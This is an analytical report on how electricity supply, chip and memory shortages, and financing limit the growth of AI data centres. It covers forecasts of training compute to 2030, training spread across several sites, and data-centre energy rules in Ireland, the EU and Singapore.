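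Data centres with flexible demand can use capacity that already exists. Utilities build enough to meet demand on the hottest afternoons, so some of it is idle for most of the year. Epoch AI cites a study which found that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if those data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, but in practice they would cut their load by about a quarter for about 85 hours. Google has agreed to arrangements of this kind in Indiana and Tennessee.

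Epoch AI warns that the 76-gigawatt estimate may be too optimistic, because it is hard to know how something so new would work at nearly 100 gigawatts. A data centre can use the grid's spare capacity only if nearby lines and substations can deliver it, and Ostrovsky still named grid connection points as the bottleneck in July 2026. Together, the sources could plausibly supply most of the 100 gigawatts, but with less margin than in the headline figures.

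### Electricity's share of the cost

The argument that AI companies can pay their way out depends on electricity being cheap relative to chips. Rubin provides a test. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the server manufacturer Foxconn estimates that a 1-gigawatt site would hold about 3,557 Rubin racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 256,000 GPUs, each with 3.9 kilowatts of site power. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives the average American industrial tariff as 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026. The hourly electricity cost per GPU is therefore

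3.9 kilowatts × $0.092 = $0.36

If a Rubin GPU costs about $3.57 an hour to own and run, electricity makes up 10% of that. Tripling the electricity price would raise the total by 20%, to $4.29. Electricity's share is lower in practice because sites rarely draw their full capacity. At 70% of capacity, it would be about 7%.

Electricity's share is somewhat higher in Foxconn's own figures. The company estimates that a 1-gigawatt site spends $1.3 billion a year on electricity, which implies about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that hardware depreciation is six times as much. Electricity is a seventh of the combined cost, which is about $4.06 per GPU-hour.

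Depreciation is so much larger than the electricity bill that hardware sitting idle for two months loses as much value as the site would spend on electricity in a year. If a GPU already in a warehouse could earn $3.57 an hour, its owner would gain by running it at any electricity price up to about 92 cents per kilowatt-hour ($3.57 ÷ 3.9), ignoring other running costs. This is ten times the industrial tariff.

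Electricity can be a hard limit even if it is a small share of costs, because that share determines how much buyers will bid, not how soon new supply arrives. If a factory can make only 100 transformers this year, higher bids affect who gets them but don't increase the number. Operators also can't make up for missing electricity by spending more on something else, because a GPU produces nothing without its 3.9 kilowatts. Over several years, high prices bring more supply as factories expand and buyers turn to costlier sources such as small turbines. Electricity is therefore more likely to limit the speed of the buildout than its eventual size.

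### Chips, memory and money

AI chips are in short supply as well as power. Epoch AI reports that demand for them still exceeds supply, even though the computing capacity sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If electricity were the only limit, operators would have little use for more chips and NVIDIA would have trouble selling them. The chip shortage doesn't rule out a power shortage, though, since companies order chips long before their sites are ready and may lack chips at some sites and power at others.

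Memory is scarce too. In a blog post, Alderson reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and attributes most data-centre delays to a mix of power, chips, memory and construction labour.

Demand for AI output seems to be growing faster than all of these supplies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's Blackwell chips, if they all ran the large open model Kimi K2.6, could produce between 500 million tokens per second for requests with very long inputs and 20 billion for shorter ones. This capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, but growing about tenfold a year. The demand figures are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind them are. Customers would see the same kind of shortage whether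 it came from too few chips or too little electricity.

Chip production may become a tighter limit than electricity for the leading developers. So far their compute has grown faster than the industry's by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects this to end within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take a dramatic change in the economy.

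One argument reported by The Information is that capital, not computing, is the main bottleneck. Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and McKinsey projects that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The Information puts the total investment needed at close to $7 trillion. The largest cloud companies are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own cash flow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined capital spending was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

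Lenders have so far been willing to cover the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing power. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that debt but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, partly because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment.

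This is good evidence that money was available in 2026, but it covers only one developer, whose revenue was growing very fast. Supplier guarantees also concentrate the risk. If AI revenue fell short, Broadcom and Google would lose sales and have to cover their customers' debts at the same time.

### China has the power but not the chips

China is a natural comparison because it has plenty of electricity and few advanced chips. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and wrote on X that people everywhere took the energy supply for granted, according to Fortune (2025). China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added 51. Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months, according to Anthropic. The investment bank Macquarie estimates that China's AI sector will need 1–5% as much power by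 2030 as the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50–70% for the United States.

Chinese chips use much more electricity for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about 1.87 picojoules per operation and NVIDIA's GB200 rack about 0.81, both counted for the whole system, in the figures that Ma published. Subsidised electricity in some Chinese provinces costs about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 9.1 cents for American industry in the same comparison. The relative electricity cost per operation is

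(1.87 ÷ 0.81) × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) = 1.42

Chinese operators pay about 40% more for electricity, although one passage in the translated article gives the figure as 140%. If electricity were a tenth of their total costs, as it is for Rubin in the United States, the extra 40% would raise those costs by only about 4%.

The same gap appears in a working data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent, about 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2. In early November the site's total computing capacity was 7% of Colossus 2's.

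China has plenty of electricity, but its AI sector has stayed small. About 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone there, including chips made in China. Epoch AI identifies the supply of high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint, and estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much available in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that importing three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If each chip needed 1,500 watts, as in an H100 cluster, they would need about 4.5 gigawatts, roughly 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Much of that capacity was solar and wind, which don't run all the time, but the chips would still need only a small share of the power it supplies.

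This comparison supports Epoch AI's view that an advantage in electricity doesn't decide much by itself. It also suggests that energy efficiency matters less to an operator with few chips and plenty of power. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only as far as its chip supply allows.

### What operators do when power is short

An operator short of power tries to get the most computing from each watt, while one short of chips tries to get the most from each chip. Rubin has two power settings, and the higher one raises a rack's power by 20%, to 227 kilowatts. With 100 megawatts for computing, an operator could run 440 racks at the higher setting or 528 at the lower one. If the higher setting raises performance by 10%, the 528 slower racks would do as much work as 480 faster ones, a gain of 9%. But the extra 88 racks would cost about $800 million at Foxconn's price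 of $9.1 million each, or $20 million for each additional rack's worth of output. Paying more than double the usual price makes sense only if the operator can't get the power to run more racks at the higher setting. Operators can also shift power within a site, from jobs that are waiting for memory to jobs that would speed up with more power.

The same logic applies to replacing old chips early. An operator with spare electricity should keep an H100 running as long as it earns more than its running costs, and its electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. An operator at the limit of its grid connection also has to consider what else could use that power. A 150-megawatt site with 100,000 H100s, like xAI's first Colossus, could run about 38,000 Rubins instead. Together, they would have 3.4 times the peak 8-bit speed of the H100s but about 1.6 times the 16-bit speed. The new chips would cost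 about $4.9 billion, and the operator would probably have to refit the building for liquid cooling. With AI chips in short supply, many operators would do better to find a second site and run both generations.

Operators therefore choose sites largely by how soon they can get electricity there. According to Epoch AI's account of Anthropic's financing, a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order is worth far more than an empty plot of land. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack used five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each, with several developers, instead of waiting for one large site. In the United States, Texas, Ohio and Virginia have the most large AI data centres, and many new ones are near major power infrastructure. Splitting a single training run between distant sites would ease the electricity constraint further, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt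 sites first.

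## Forecasts to 2030 if power or efficiency stalls

If the power of the largest AI data centres keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, their computing capacity will rise about 28-fold in four years even if chips stop getting more efficient. If power grows by only 30% a year, capacity will rise 3-fold without efficiency gains and 11-fold with gains of 40% a year. Efficiency therefore matters most when electricity is scarce. Forecasters have so far underestimated how fast AI companies could add power, and they disagree about how much slower growth in computing capacity would delay AI capabilities.

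### How power enters a forecast

The number of operations in a training run follows from the computing rate and the time the run lasts:

training compute = power × efficiency × utilisation × duration

Forecasters usually start from the size of training run they expect developers to want, then calculate the power it would need. They hold utilisation constant, because EPRI found no clear trend in it. Runs could last longer than they do now. Grok 3 may have trained for about 120 days, and the longest disclosed large run, for Falcon-180B, took 180 days. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last more than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Extending a run from 100 days to that limit would multiply training compute by a little over four, but developers could make that gain only once.

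### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
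| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is a constraint because a model's layers must run one after another, which sets a minimum time for each training step. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips.

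To find the power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by then (28% a year), a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long:

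5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

Two hundred times 27 megawatts is between 5 and 6 gigawatts, which Epoch AI gave as 6.

It then estimated how much power one developer could get. American data centres of all kinds had about 40 gigawatts of capacity. At 15% growth a year, they would have 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it needed.

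### The 2025 forecast

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI forecast the power draw of the largest training runs directly. They estimated a range for the growth of each factor.

| Factor | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 4.2× (3.6–4.9×) |
| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of a run | 26–50% | 10–20% |

The leading chips' 40% annual gain in efficiency is near the middle of the assumed range. The upper end also assumes a switch to 8-bit training. Run length grows more slowly than before because many runs already exceed 100 days and developers are under pressure to release new models every few months. At 15% growth a year, a 100-day run would become a 200-day run by 2030.

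Epoch AI drew random combinations from these ranges. The power of the largest run grew 2.6-fold a year in the middle case, and between 2.2- and 2.9-fold in 80% of the draws. The trend stood at about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025, so five years later it would reach

80 megawatts × 2.2⁵ = 4 gigawatts

80 megawatts × 2.6⁵ = 9.5 gigawatts

80 megawatts × 2.9⁵ = 16 gigawatts

The published forecast is 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Sixteen gigawatts is over 1% of American generating capacity.

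The forecast exceeds the historical trend of 2.2-fold a year mainly because it assumes that training runs will stop getting much longer. If training compute still keeps quadrupling, developers will need more chips running at once. EPRI points out that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, and power would then stay on the old trend. EPRI also did not model whether anyone could supply this much electricity, so the forecast describes only demand.

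### How the forecasts have held up

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power available to AI was far too low. The United States probably has about 32 gigawatts of AI capacity now, already more than the 30 gigawatts Epoch AI expected for 2030. The estimate was too low because Epoch AI used utilities' and analysts' growth forecasts as a stand-in for what was feasible. It acknowledged at the time that this was arguably conservative, and AI companies turned out to be willing to pay for turbines and build their own supply.

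EPRI's total was also low. EPRI assumed 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, growing by 60–70% a year. At 64%, one of its central rates, capacity would reach about 27 gigawatts at the start of 2027 and 44 gigawatts in early 2028. The rough estimate for late 2026 is already 44 gigawatts. The 10-gigawatt starting figure may explain part of the gap, since nobody had a good count of AI data centres in early 2025.

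The forecast implies that a single run will draw between 390 and 670 megawatts at the start of 2027, which each of the five largest sites could supply. However, a site's capacity is only an upper limit on the power a run there can draw, and developers rarely publish how much power their runs use, so this part of the forecast is still largely untested. Construction has mostly followed the plans that EPRI collected. OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, and Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at 824 megawatts in November, or roughly 1 to 1.15 gigawatts with cooling.

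Progress toward the forecast efficiency gain depends on the number format used in training. The 2024 study projected an eightfold gain by 2030 over an H100 working in 16 bits. Developers who can train in 8 bits are well ahead of that schedule, because Rubin already provides a gain of 5.4 to 6.9 times, depending on its power setting. Those who have to stay with 16 bits are well behind it, with a gain of 1.2 to 1.6 times.

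An older forecast also underestimated growth. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned after 2020 that growth in AI computing could not last and might already be slowing, citing the cost of training and the limited supply of chips. The largest model of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing as a well-known model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has since grown fivefold a year, so any slowdown has been very slight.

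That record is a reason to doubt confident predictions of an imminent limit, but it doesn't show that the trend can continue for long. EPRI expects this growth to slow by the 2030s at the latest unless the economy changes drastically, because costs and power both roughly double every year and at that rate would rise about a thousandfold in a decade.

### How much of the growth comes from efficiency

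Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. In September Epoch AI found that the record for power had doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of the two is the growth in computing per watt:

3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.4

This matches the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading chips, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When Epoch AI added random errors of a realistic size to its data, annual growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold. Dividing by the 2.3-fold growth in power gives efficiency growth of between zero and 120% a year. The calculation is also partly circular, because the capacity estimates already assume a chip efficiency. Few owners disclose their chips, so for most sites Epoch AI multiplies its estimate of the power by the efficiency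 of the chips that the owner usually buys.

Comparing the chips suggests a lower figure, about 21% a year. The record holders of 2024 used H100s or chips of similar age, and many of today's use Blackwell. Over those two years, the gain from an H100 to a GB200 was 47% more operations per joule.

The forecasts also depend on the definition of an H100 equivalent. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Comparing 16-bit speeds instead would not change Blackwell's figure, but it would lower Rubin's from 8.8 H100s to 4.0.

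Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana shows how much measured capacity can depend on numerical precision. Epoch AI expects the site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, and its planned computing equipment will need 1,632 megawatts. That is about 440 watts per H100 equivalent, half as much as at Colossus 2, so the estimate probably assumes Rubin chips or something similar. If all the chips are Rubins, Hyperion would have 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 at 8-bit precision, but only about 1.15 times at 16-bit. From 2027 on, much of the measured growth in site capacity will come from lower-precision number formats, and developers will benefit only if they train in them.

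### Four years of growth

The table projects the largest site from late 2026 to late 2030. It starts with Colossus 2, which has 1.475 million H100 equivalents. If a developer used the whole site for one 16-bit run of 100 days at 35% utilisation, the run would have

1.475 million × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 4.4 × 10²⁷ operations

which is about 11 times as many as Grok 3's.

| Power growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Compute after four years | Efficiency's share of the doublings | A 100-day run on the whole site |
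|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 1.4× | 107× | 29% | 4.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.3× | 1.2× | 58× | 18% | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.3× | none | 28× | 0% | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.3× | 1.4× | 11× | 56% | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 6× | 41% | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 1.3× | none | 3× | 0% | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

If power grows 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, compute rises 11-fold in four years. That is about 3.5 doublings, of which efficiency contributes 1.9. The resulting training run would use about 120 times as much compute as Grok 3's, or about a quarter of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030.

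An efficiency gain of 40% a year would continue the past trend, but it would probably require developers to move most of their arithmetic to 8 and then 4 bits. A gain of 20% a year is close to what the next manufacturing processes offer if memory and links improve little. The cases with no gain are slightly more pessimistic than NVIDIA's record at 16-bit precision since 2022. Physical limits don't constrain any of these cases, since even four years of 40% gains would use only a small part of the remaining room for improvement.

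Power growth of 2.3-fold a year would be very hard to sustain at one site. After four years, the computing equipment alone would need 35 gigawatts, more than all American AI data centres have today. The sites now planned suggest slower growth, of about 1.5-fold a year. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts for computing in the second quarter of 2028, compared with 1,246 at Colossus 2. If power grew at that rate, compute would rise 19-fold over four years with efficiency gains of 40% a year, 10-fold with 20% and 5-fold with none. Building a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years, so few unannounced projects could change this growth rate before late 2028.

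Growth of 1.3-fold a year is close to several forecasts for AI as a whole. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* reports the International Energy Agency's base case, in which AI data centres use 155 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 465 in 2030, or 25% growth a year. If the United States added 10 gigawatts a year to its present 32, growth would average 22% a year. A leading developer could grow faster than the industry for a time by taking a larger share of it.

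Longer training runs and better utilisation would partly offset a stall. Lengthening runs by 15% a year would increase training compute 1.75-fold in four years, and raising utilisation from 35% to 50% would increase it 1.4-fold. Together they would raise growth in the worst case from 3-fold to 7-fold. Neither gain could continue for much longer.

The scenarios treat power and efficiency as independent, which is reasonable only when power is the constraint. If efficiency stalls while power is easy to buy, developers could compensate by buying more power. Without efficiency gains, 107-fold growth in compute would require 107 times the power instead of 28 times.

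Compute growth may also slow for reasons unrelated to electricity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing at the time, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars by about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this by about five years. The delay arises partly because investors want to see returns from one cluster before they pay for the next.

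### Training across many sites

A developer that can't get 10 gigawatts in one place can divide a training run among several sites. The largest American power station generates about 7 gigawatts, less than a single 10-gigawatt site would need. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run spread over about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a run of that size into ten more manageable blocks of a gigawatt each.

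Each site keeps a copy of the same model. On each training step, every site processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then exchange these changes, average them and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. Distance delays each exchange, since light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through optical fibre, but this is tolerable if a step takes seconds.

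The volume of data places a bigger demand on the links between data centres. For a model with 10 trillion weights, one set of updates at 16 bits per weight is 160 terabits. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centres to be on trend by 2030. Sending one set of updates would take 0.04 seconds each way at 4 petabits per second and 1.6 seconds at 100 terabits per second. Epoch AI estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second would support training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ operations, so it expected power supply to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

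Google has already trained its Gemini models across several metropolitan areas and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Spreading a training run further would open up much more capacity, because most AI chips are not in the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, in late 2025 13 large American sites held only about 15% of the computing power delivered worldwide. If one company controlled a third of American AI capacity and used 80% of that for training, as the 2024 study assumed, it could already assemble about 8 gigawatts, over six times the power for computing at Colossus 2.

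Distributed training gets around the limit on a single grid connection, but it doesn't reduce the total power or number of chips that a run needs. It also requires new fibre, and slow links leave chips idle, so developers will probably build large single sites first. In the scenarios above, it helps where power grows quickly nationally but not at any one site, and does little if power is scarce everywhere.

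### Dividing power between training and use

An AI company has to divide its electricity among training runs, experiments and inference, the work of answering users. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the industry split its power roughly equally among the three, but the balance has varied between companies. In 2024 OpenAI planned to spend $3 billion on computing for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Facebook reported in 2022 that inference took 70% of its AI power, though this was probably before it began training very large language models.

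Suppose a company has 3 gigawatts, split equally among training, experiments and inference, and its supply grows 30% a year. After four years it has 8.6 gigawatts. If its users want three times as many tokens each year and the energy per token halves each year, inference power grows 50% a year and reaches 5.1 gigawatts. That leaves 3.5 gigawatts for training and experiments, up from 2, or growth of only 15% a year. If chip efficiency improves 40% a year, the company's training compute would rise about 7-fold in four years, instead of the 11-fold it would reach if training's power grew as fast as the total supply.

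If the power needed for inference doubled every year, it would reach 16 gigawatts, nearly twice the company's whole supply. The company would then have to raise prices, limit use or give up training larger models. Epoch AI's rough estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year suggests this pressure is real.

The split between training and inference may stay near even. A theoretical analysis cited by EPRI found that developers should spend about the same on each, because a better-trained model needs less computing to give an equally good answer, and heavier use justifies spending more on training. This makes a complete shift to inference unlikely, but the ratio could still change. Inference is also easier to spread across sites because it doesn't need one large connected cluster, so a company short of power at its main site could send users' requests elsewhere and keep that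 site for training.

Cheaper output can increase total electricity use, which economists call the rebound effect. Its size depends on how much efficiency lowers the price and how strongly buyers respond. Suppose a 1% fall in price raises token use by about 2%. If a new chip halves the energy per token but produces tokens no faster, the cost per token falls by only about 5%, because electricity is about a tenth of the cost. Token use rises by about 11%, and total electricity use falls to 55% of its former level. If each chip also produces twice as many tokens for the same money, the cost per token halves, token use quadruples, and total electricity use doubles.

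New AI chips usually do both, so a large rebound is plausible. Ostrovsky reports that bigger models and growing demand have outweighed the energy savings from better software and hardware. About 1 billion people a week were using ChatGPT by June 2026, some 20 times as many as in 2023. According to Mytton, reasoning models also produce more tokens per task, and software agents turn one request into many model calls. EPRI notes that every large American cloud company announced more AI investment for 2025 after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable model trained with about a tenth of the usual computing.

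This evidence doesn't measure the rebound, because many people would have started using AI even if its energy cost had stayed the same, and the cloud companies had other reasons to invest. It does show that efficiency gains so far haven't been enough to hold down total electricity use. If the power supply is fixed, the rebound can't raise electricity use, so extra demand raises the price of tokens and draws power away from training.

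### How much a slowdown would delay capabilities

AI developers get better models from better algorithms as well as from more computing. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed to reach a given result by about two-thirds each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. This is much faster than chips are improving in efficiency, so the effect of a power limit on capabilities depends largely on whether algorithmic progress would also slow down.

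*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) models the extreme case of constant power. It multiplies efficiency by power and adds up the result over time to get total computing. It then applies a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error in predicting text (its training loss) falls as computing grows. In this law, the loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.048, so cutting the loss by 32% takes about 3,000 times as much computing. With constant power, that would take 3,000 years if efficiency didn't improve, about 20 years if it doubled every two years, which is close to the trend for chips, and about 6 years if it doubled every six months.

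Lu counts algorithmic progress as part of efficiency. If chips improved 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, efficiency would grow 4.2-fold a year, slightly faster than doubling every six months. On these figures, progress under a fixed power supply would be very slow with better hardware alone, but algorithms could keep it going. The model is optimistic in that it treats all the computing a company has ever used as if it had gone into a single run.

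A more direct approach uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizons grow in proportion to computing:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here means the exponential rate, such as doublings per year. The paper fits the ratio to OpenAI's models, which have the most data, and takes future computing from OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030. It finds longer delays for longer tasks and higher reliability, because models would reach those milestones later, and more of the wait would fall in the slow period that follows the fast growth.

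The table shows how much the growth of time horizons depends on algorithms. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that computing and time horizons had both historically grown 3- to 4-fold a year, so the baseline is 3.5-fold annual growth for both. The table gives the time for horizons to rise 100-fold, for example from one hour to about two and a half working weeks. The middle column assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computing, as the formula implies. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless, and that horizons depend on the combined growth of computing and algorithms.

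| Growth in computing per year | Years to a 100-fold longer horizon, if algorithms slow too | Years, if algorithms don't slow |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× (past trend) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.82× (power 1.3×, efficiency 1.4×) | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 1.56× (power 1.3×, efficiency 1.2×) | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| 1.3× (power 1.3×, no efficiency gain) | 17.6 | 6.4 |

With slow power growth and steady efficiency gains, the delay is about four years if algorithmic progress slows and under a year and a half if it doesn't. If efficiency also stalls, the delay is almost 14 years if algorithmic progress slows and under three if it doesn't.

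Researchers who expect long delays point out that finding better algorithms also takes computing. Ostrovsky reports Epoch AI's estimates that the final training run used less than a quarter of each company's research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. A limit on power would reduce this work too, and some tests must be large because an idea that works in a small one can fail at full scale.

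The LessWrong post argues the opposite, concluding from recent experience that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. Its author estimates that in 2024 and 2025 companies made about two years' worth of extra progress without raising their computing costs any faster than before. They did this largely by scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This used only a fraction of total training compute.

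Part of that gain may not be repeatable. When reinforcement learning takes up a small share of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold with little effect on the total, but once it takes up half, any further increase requires more total compute. The author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 but said progress might instead speed up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities does not show a slowdown yet. It has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

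Other estimates of the delay are modest. In one, from the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, growth slows once companies have built 5-gigawatt sites, mainly because a site that size costs about $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. Performance that the older trend implied for 2030 would then arrive between 2030 and 2032. That performance is enough for month-long tasks at 50% reliability, but not at 80%.

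The actual delays would probably fall between those in the table's two columns. Algorithmic progress has continued through large changes in how developers use computing, so it is unlikely to slow in full proportion to computing growth. But it would probably slow somewhat, because most research computing goes to experiments. A developer with a fixed power supply could protect its experiments by training smaller final models or serving fewer users, which would bring its delays closer to the shorter ones but reduce its revenue.

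## 2019 to 2026: Rules that act on data-centre electricity

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the electricity system's needs. Operators had to consider whether the site was in a constrained area, had its own generation and could cut its demand on request. The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but the law firm William Fry, in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, judged the criteria so onerous that they amounted to one.

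A new policy replaced that direction in December 2025. For data centres with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts), DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists two main conditions:

- The operator must provide new generation, on the site or nearby, that it can turn on when needed.
- New renewable generation must cover at least 80% of the data centre's annual demand.

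The grid operators must still take account of local constraints. The generators will also have to supply homes and businesses, according to the Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

To meet the renewable condition, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts on average would need renewable sources that supply an average of 80 megawatts. Onshore wind farms produce perhaps 30% of their rated output over a year, so the operator would have to get about 270 megawatts of wind farms built. AI companies can probably afford this more easily than other data-centre operators, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI chip.

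In its *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025), the Irish regulator, CRU, said it aimed to keep supply secure, stay within the limits of the network and meet the country's renewable and carbon targets. Under the policy, Irish data centres could start growing again, with their own generation. It is too early to know how many operators will accept the terms.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

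The EU's rules have mostly been about reporting. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as total energy use, PUE and water consumption to a European database. The requirement serves climate policy and does not limit any site's consumption.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to models instead of buildings. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The act uses training compute as its measure of capability and presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

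Governments have restricted data centres' electricity use since 2019, nearly always to protect household bills, the grid or the climate. The main exception is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026, which would halt construction until Congress regulates AI. China is reportedly the only country to set an efficiency standard for the chips themselves. The rules have limited construction in a few places and led some operators to supply their own power. Worldwide AI capacity has kept growing quickly, so any effect on the total has probably been small.

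### Singapore's pause

In 2019 Singapore told the industry it was pausing data-centre growth. Its Economic Development Board (EDB) cited the land, water and energy that data centres use, and the government's climate commitments. The pause lasted about four years. Since then, operators have had to compete for limited new capacity.

Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022) reports that the draft conditions for the first competition allowed at most three winners, with 10 to 30 megawatts each, and capped power usage effectiveness (PUE) at 1.3. Cooling and electrical losses could therefore take no more than 23% of a site's electricity (0.3 ÷ 1.3). In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). A second competition opened in December 2025 with at least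 200 megawatts on offer, and Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* reports that operators using green energy could get more.

The two rounds total about 280 megawatts, less than a quarter of the power for computing at Colossus 2, so the policy held back building in Singapore. Some of the demand probably moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, which had a data-centre boom in the same years, but Johor's cheaper land and power would have attracted some of those projects anyway.

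A PUE limit regulates the building and does not affect the choice of chips. A well-cooled hall of P100s from 2016 could pass Singapore's limit as easily as one full of H100s, although the P100s use 20 times as much energy per 16-bit operation.

### Grid connections around Dublin

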